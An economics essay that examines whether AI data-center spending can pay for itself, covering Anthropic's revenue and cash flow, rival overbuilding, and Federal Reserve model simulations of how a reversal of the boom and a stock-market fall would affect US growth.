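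Investors in Anthropic also make a profit on paper when its valuation rises. The valuation went from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Ignoring the new shares issued in between, an investor with a 5% share would have gained about $29 billion, none of it from customer payments.

Suppliers also lend to their customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom, through notes, to rent chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Telecom equipment makers lent to their customers in the late 1990s and lost heavily when those customers failed.

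Circular revenue is easy to overestimate because sales made through an AI company's investors can look circular. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in the company, sell it computing and compete with it. But if a hospital buys Anthropic's models through Amazon's marketplace, the hospital's money is new to the AI industry. The marketplace share shows that Anthropic depends on its partners to reach customers, which is a separate weakness from circular revenue.

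Cash flow is a better test. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, even after it paid for computing, so its customers as a group were covering the computing bill. OpenAI's costs were twice its revenue, so its operations can't have produced surplus cash unless an unusually large part of those costs was non-cash. Perkins's objection therefore fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic, whose accounts were not yet public when he wrote.

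Some of Anthropic's customers are AI start-ups that spend investors' money, and the prospectus figures don't show how many. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue over the nine months but 21% in the third quarter, so the business is spreading to more buyers.

### Signs of new outside money

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The money came from outside investors who expect to get it back. It can pay the computing bill for a while, but it isn't evidence that the computing is worth its price.

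Spending by ordinary firms would be better evidence. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Optimists see that small share as room to grow. It also means most of these firms could afford to experiment with AI without knowing whether it saves them money.

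The charts by Slok and colleagues include data from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, on how much firms spent on AI per employee in June:

| Firms ranked by AI spending | Monthly spending per employee |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,449 |
| Top 10% | $611 |
| Median | $11 |

The median firm among Ramp's clients, who may not be typical of American business, buys about one $20 subscription for every two employees. The illustration's $231 billion in annual revenue would come to about $120 a month for each of roughly 160 million American workers, or eleven times what the median firm spends per employee. Foreign customers and consumers would pay part of that revenue, so the amount needed per American worker is lower. Still, the boom now depends on a small number of very heavy users.

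The most convincing sign that the spending can pay for itself would be growth among firms outside technology that pay for AI out of their own earnings and keep paying after trial discounts end. Longer contracts would also help, since Anthropic's $13.8 billion of orders is far smaller than its commitments. The hyperscalers could settle much of the argument by publishing their AI revenue excluding sales to companies in which they own shares.

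### What the investment implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter ask what the companies must believe for the capex to make sense, rather than whether revenue justifies it. They assume that the investment earns exactly its required return.

In their model, if AI computing becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as much of it. The calculation needs a starting point and a total. The same five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If that only replaced equipment with a four-year life, they owned four times as much, or $620 billion. Their total capex for 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, is $2,452 billion. The authors then look for the multiple that uses up this sum:

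new capital: $620 billion × (2.69 − 1) ≈ $1,050 billion

replacing old equipment in the first year: $155 billion

replacing equipment in the next three years: 3 × 25% × $1,670 billion ≈ $1,250 billion

The three add up to about $2,450 billion, so the spending makes sense if AI computing has become roughly 2.7 times as productive. More than half of the money only replaces equipment that wears out, so the required multiple depends on how long a chip lasts. It falls to 2.1 with an eight-year life and rises to 3.0 with a three-year life.

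The estimate has two weak points. Capex for 2027 is 44% of the total, and Wachter and Wachter had to estimate it because no company had given guidance. They also treat all 2022 capex as AI investment. If some of it went to warehouses and ordinary servers, the companies started with less AI capital, and the required increase in productivity is larger.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation measures what managers believe, and they can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and cite the fiber-optic boom as an example. McCarthy's similar calculation for telephone companies in 2000 implied that they expected very fast profit growth, but the industry collapsed. Later productivity figures can be compared with the 2.7, but it is not evidence that the spending will pay off.

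### How rivals can overbuild

The companies could spend too much even if every manager judged the market correctly. Suppose five companies can each spend $100 billion on data centers to serve a market that will bring in $400 billion in total, after running costs. If all five build, each gets $80 billion back and loses $20 billion. But a company that stays out while the others build loses $50 billion of its existing business to them. Each company therefore builds to avoid the larger loss, and together they lose $100 billion, even though all five would do better if none of them built.

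Wachter and Wachter discuss a related argument by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz about research races in which the winner takes most of the market. Each company invests for the chance of winning, so several pay for the same research that one could have done. The hyperscalers are likewise building to serve many of the same customers.

Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required increase in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so each company's spending implies that it expects a large increase even without rivals. The calculation doesn't show that all the companies can meet their expectations at once, because if Microsoft and Google both build for the same customer, at least one of them will fall short.

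Companies may also build too little, either because they face little competition and want to keep prices high or because their managers are cautious. Overbuilding seems the greater risk at present, since prices are falling and five companies are raising their budgets at once, but computing is still in short supply, so it hasn't happened yet. If it does, customers will get cheap computing, much as internet companies got cheap fiber after 2001. They will have less time to benefit, because chips become outdated even when unused, whereas unused fiber can remain useful for years.

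## Economic models: what a fall in spending would do

If the companies decide they have overbuilt and cut their budgets, the direct loss to US output will be small, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. The indirect effects are harder to work out, because a cut would also lower wages, share prices and interest rates, which all affect one another. Economists use large models to keep track of such effects, and in November 2026 Furman used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the data-center boom.

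### How the Fed's model works

The Federal Reserve describes its model, FRB/US, as a "large-scale estimated general equilibrium model". "General equilibrium" means the model covers the whole economy at once, and "estimated" means economists chose many of its numbers to fit past data. Fed staff have used it since 1996. According to Furman, it has 284 equations, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data on households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. In one equation, household spending rises with income and wealth, and in another, home building falls when borrowing costs rise. Many of the rest are definitions, such as GDP as the sum of its parts.

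Suppose a data-center developer pays an electrician an extra $1,000. The electrician spends some of it in a restaurant, which gives its staff more hours, and they spend more too. If this happens all over the country when nearly everyone already has a job, prices rise faster. The Fed then raises interest rates, and some families put off buying a house. FRB/US calculates these changes one quarter at a time. To measure an event's effect, an economist runs the model with and without the event and subtracts one result from the other.

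### Furman's simulation of the boom

Furman starts with the same excess spending as in his direct calculation, 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, with 75% of it imported.

He then models the Fed's response with an inertial policy rule, a formula that raises the interest rate when inflation is too high or the economy is producing more than it can sustain, but only part of the way each quarter. If the formula gives 5%, the current rate is 4% and the Fed closes 15% of the gap each quarter, the rate rises to 4.15% and then to about 4.28%. The boom arrived when the economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment and inflation was above its target, so the rule raises rates. Higher rates offset some of the growth, mainly by reducing housing and other spending that depends on loans.

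People in the simulation form their expectations from past patterns in the data, so they don't spend in advance based on what AI can do. Furman also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so the results measure only the extra demand for goods and workers.

| Furman's simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 |
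| Buildout and stock-market gains together | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Buildout alone stays at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 |
| Buildout alone grows by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 |

These figures compare the level of GDP with what it would have been without the boom. They are not additions to growth in a single year. In the third row, spending stays at the share of GDP that Furman expects by the end of 2026, and its effect grows a little more and then levels off.

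The first result matches Furman's direct calculation, which also gave about 0.3% of GDP after subtracting imports. Counting only the 25% of spending that isn't imported gives 0.4% for the third row and about 0.65% for the fourth, close to the results from the 284 equations. The extra spending by newly hired workers and the restraint from higher interest rates seem to roughly cancel out, so the import share is by far the most important assumption in this part of the simulation.

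### Adding the stock market

The stock market doubles the effect on GDP and triples the effect on unemployment. Furman notes that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. When share prices rise, people who own shares feel richer and spend more, even if they don't sell. Economists call this the wealth effect. A much smaller share of this extra spending goes to imports than of data-center spending.

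How much more people spend when their shares rise in value is uncertain. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn uses a Bank of France estimate, by Bigot and Espic, that people spend 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. On that estimate, rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025. Bivens uses 2 cents in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*. Fortune (2025) reports the economist Yaros's calculation that a single year of gains in technology shares would lift annual consumption by nearly $250 billion. That is about 0.8% of GDP, well over twice what the stock market adds in Furman's simulation.

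Part of the difference arises because Furman's simulation includes higher interest rates from the Fed, which offset some of the extra spending, whereas Yaros's estimate is for consumption alone. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning Washington think tank, also has a larger total than Furman. Its *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* finds that AI capex and consumption from the stock boom are together adding more than a percentage point to GDP growth. Furman's 0.6% built up over more than two years, or less than 0.3 points a year. The institute calls the import share of AI investment "an open and important question", and a smaller allowance for imports would explain some of the gap.

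### Running the boom backward

In FRB/US, a fall in spending has about the opposite effect of an equal rise. If the data-center boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, Furman finds that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. He describes this as "nothing resembling a recession".

The two years add up to 0.75 points, slightly more than the boom has added so far. This is probably because the boom would add a bit more before it ended, and because interest rates that had risen to restrain it would take time to come down.

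The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Subtracting Furman's half point leaves 1.8%. The true figure might be a little higher, because the IMF already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so the subtraction counts some of that slowdown twice.

Chinn reaches a similar conclusion without a large model. Investment and imports of computers would fall together, so if a dollar of each has about the same knock-on effect, the end of the boom would have little net effect on GDP. He then considers a loss of about $3 trillion in share values, which assumes the market does not recover from its autumn fall by the end of the year. If households spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by about $81 billion, or 0.25% of GDP. Consumption had grown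 by 2.5% over the previous year, so the economy would slow but keep growing.

In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, study larger crashes, in which the S&P 500 falls by 25%, 35% or 50%. They combine data on how much stock households own with estimates of how strongly households react when its value falls. They project "substantive declines" in consumption, with important consequences for the business cycle.

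A rough calculation requires only a starting value for household shareholdings. Bivens estimates that households would lose $10 trillion if share prices fell by a quarter, from 40 times companies' earnings to 30 times. This implies that their shares were worth $40 trillion before the fall. The table applies the three falls in share prices to that $40 trillion, using the wealth effects that Bivens and Chinn use and a GDP of $32.3 trillion.

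| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost, $ trillion | Fall in yearly spending, $ billion | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 200–270 | 0.6–0.8% |
| 35% | 14 | 280–378 | 0.9–1.2% |
| 50% | 20 | 400–540 | 1.2–1.7% |

If the buildout also ended completely, Furman's 0.3% would add to the loss, bringing the worst case to about 2% of GDP. Losing that much in one year would wipe out most of the 2.3% growth that the IMF expects. The actual first-year loss should be smaller, because households usually adjust over more than a year and the Fed would probably cut interest rates. But even a small additional shock would be enough to turn such a year into a recession, and a 50% fall in share prices would probably lead to one.

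### What the model handles poorly

Furman warns that FRB/US is "just one model, not the definitive truth", and that a full answer needs several approaches. He also asks whether the mild reversal it predicts is correct, and he sees the main risk in the stock market, not in the data centers. In an earlier interview, in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, he guessed at "a shallow recession, but one that is very treatable", apparently with an AI bust in mind, which is still mild but worse than the simulated outcome.

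The weakest assumption is that a fall in spending would have the opposite effect of a rise. A boom can build gradually as lenders compete to make loans, but a bust can bring defaults, which have no equivalent in a boom. Lenders collect only the agreed interest even if a developer's profits rise by $1 billion, but if the developer fails, they may lose most of what they lent and refuse credit to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. FRB/US includes interest rates and risk premiums for the economy as a whole but no individual lenders that can fail, so it can't show what would happen if CoreWeave defaulted, which funds held its debt, or which of them would have to sell other assets.

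Panic is difficult to model for a similar reason. If the model assumes that people form expectations from past data, they change their minds slowly, while real investors can all try to sell on the same afternoon. An economist can add a sudden crash or a jump in borrowing costs to FRB/US and use the model to calculate the consequences. But the economist has to choose the size of the crash, which is what we would most like to know. Chinn has the same reservation about his own estimate. He concludes "So who knows" because a disorderly market would raise uncertainty, which itself makes people and businesses spend less.

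Because a few companies make up so much of the stock market, a sudden fall is more likely to spread. In his June paper for the European Central Bank, Slok points out that the ten largest companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, and that index funds must hold them in that proportion. Most of the ten are tied to AI. A model with a single total for household wealth includes the loss but not how it reaches pension funds, lenders and employers at the same time. It also counts a dollar lost by a billionaire the same as a dollar lost by someone about to retire, who is more likely to cut spending as a result.

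Bank supervisors have similar worries. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on 10 November that disappointing returns on AI could cause a large fall in share prices (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction*, 2026). She added that complex financing makes it harder to judge who would lose money if a borrower failed. AI-related borrowing should exceed $800 billion in 2026. If supervisors can't tell who would bear those losses, no one can model them with any confidence.

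### Where Slok and Furman differ

Slok's August warning that data-center spending could fall as quickly as it rose, by 0.85% of GDP a year, sounds much more alarming than half a point off growth. Most of the difference disappears after the same corrections for foreign spending and imports as in the comparison with housing:

0.85 × (55% to 70%) × 25% ≈ 0.12 to 0.15 points a year

Even a fall at twice that speed would directly take only about 0.3 percentage points a year off US growth. Slok's view of how fast spending would drop is therefore compatible with Furman's view that the drop would matter little, provided that the damage doesn't spread beyond the companies' own orders.

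It is also uncertain how fast spending would fall. In December 2025 Brandsaas and colleagues estimated that US data-center investment in 2027 could be between $360 billion and $930 billion. The low figure assumes that developers start new plans at a quarter of their average pace in 2024 and 2025. Even then, spending stays above 1% of GDP, because builders are still working through older plans. But developers can drop a plan before they have spent much on it. In a speech on 27 May (Federal Reserve, 2026), Governor Lisa Cook put announced data-center plans at more than $1.5 trillion, of which companies had carried out only a small part. If developers canceled old plans as well as making fewer new ones, the low estimate would be too high.

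Interest rates are the other point of contrast. On the same day as Cook's speech, Slok (2026), in *Fed Fighting FOMO*, argued that higher rates were slowing sales of houses and cars but not the construction of data centers, because the hyperscalers' fear of missing out (FOMO) was too strong. "It doesn't matter what the Fed does", he wrote, citing forecasts of 2027 capex that had kept rising while interest rates rose.

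That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rise in capex could itself have pushed up interest rates. According to Slok's June paper, AI spending adds to inflation, which keeps the Fed's rate high, and the hyperscalers' bond sales raise the interest rates that other borrowers pay. Capex might also have grown even faster if rates had stayed low.

The claim is nonetheless plausible for companies that pay mostly from their own cash, especially because the equipment has a short life. In the earlier illustration, $646 billion of data centers cost $162 billion a year, including depreciation and a 10% return for investors. If investors want 11%, the yearly cost rises by about $6.5 billion, or 4%. By comparison, if the rate on a $270,000, 30-year mortgage rose from 6% to 7%, the monthly payment would rise by 11%, from about $1,620 to $1,800. For a company that has to replace its chips every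 five years, the price of chips matters more than the interest rate. The claim is less plausible for weaker borrowers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and by July Slok himself was writing that financing costs might eventually stop new projects.

Furman's simulation does not contradict Slok on this point, because Furman sets the path of data-center spending in advance, so the Fed's rate does not affect it. The Fed influences the simulated economy through housing and other investment. If Slok is right, lower interest rates would do little to revive data-center construction after a bust, but the Fed could still encourage people to buy houses and cars, as it did in 2001.

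Inflation might prevent the Fed from cutting rates quickly. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that inflation sped up in October and that many Fed officials favored raising rates further, possibly in December. A Fed that had just raised rates would be slow to reverse course, especially if it could not tell whether a weak quarter was the start of a bust. But many of the same officials blame data-center construction for part of the inflation, so a sharp fall in construction would remove some of the reason for keeping rates high.

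The larger disagreement is over borrowing and share prices. Slok, drawing a comparison with housing, treats a quick fall in investment as dangerous in itself, while Furman thinks the investment matters less than the wealth that came with it. Furman's account of the danger better fits the evidence of 2008, when debt turned a fall in construction into a crisis. His simulation may still understate the danger, since it includes the fall in share prices but not the unpaid loans.

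### Official scenarios

The IMF's January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update* describes a scenario in which AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder and more expensive worldwide. World growth in 2026 would then be about 2.9%, which is 0.4 percentage points below the IMF's main forecast of 3.3%. The IMF calls the impact of an AI disappointment "highly uncertain" because it depends on how lenders and investors react.

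This figure is hard to compare with Furman's. It covers the whole world, so lower imports don't offset the loss as they do for US output. If an American company cancels an order for servers, the loss to factories in Taiwan or Mexico is part of the 0.4 points. The scenario also includes a general tightening of credit, so not all of the damage comes from AI. The IMF first presented it in October 2025, before most of the past year's rise in capex. Shares and debts that depend on AI are larger now, so the same percentage fall would probably do more harm.

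The IMF also lists ways the outcome could be worse. Unused equipment could become obsolete, workers and capital would have to move to other industries at some cost, and households would spend less. The IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies*, published in April 2026, adds that international investment could reverse. Foreigners own many American shares, so a crash would make them poorer too, and they might take money out of other countries to cover their losses.

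Fed staff have begun to study how AI might affect the economy in the next few years. Rugaber reports that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, described some of the possibilities on 16 November. In one, returns on AI disappoint and share prices fall, leading to a slowdown and "a more notable rise in unemployment". Warsh did not say how large these effects would be. The Atlanta study by Mitra and Rapach is more specific about the market, though it represents their own views and not the Fed's.

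| Scenario | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit worldwide | World growth 0.4 points lower in 2026 |
| Mitra and Rapach, September 2026 | S&P 500 falls by 25%, 35% or 50% | "Substantive declines" in US consumption |
| Warsh, November 2026 | AI returns disappoint and share prices fall | US slowdown and higher unemployment |
| Furman, November 2026 | Data-center boom ends and AI share gains disappear | US growth 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second |

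In every row, at least some of the damage comes through share prices, and capex as a share of GDP does not determine the result. A useful official test would fix the fall in capex, then vary the losses on AI loans and the fall in share prices separately. Banks could report what they have lent to developers, chip-leasing vehicles and the private credit funds behind them. Supervisors could then calculate how much each bank would lose if one tenant stopped paying all of these borrowers.
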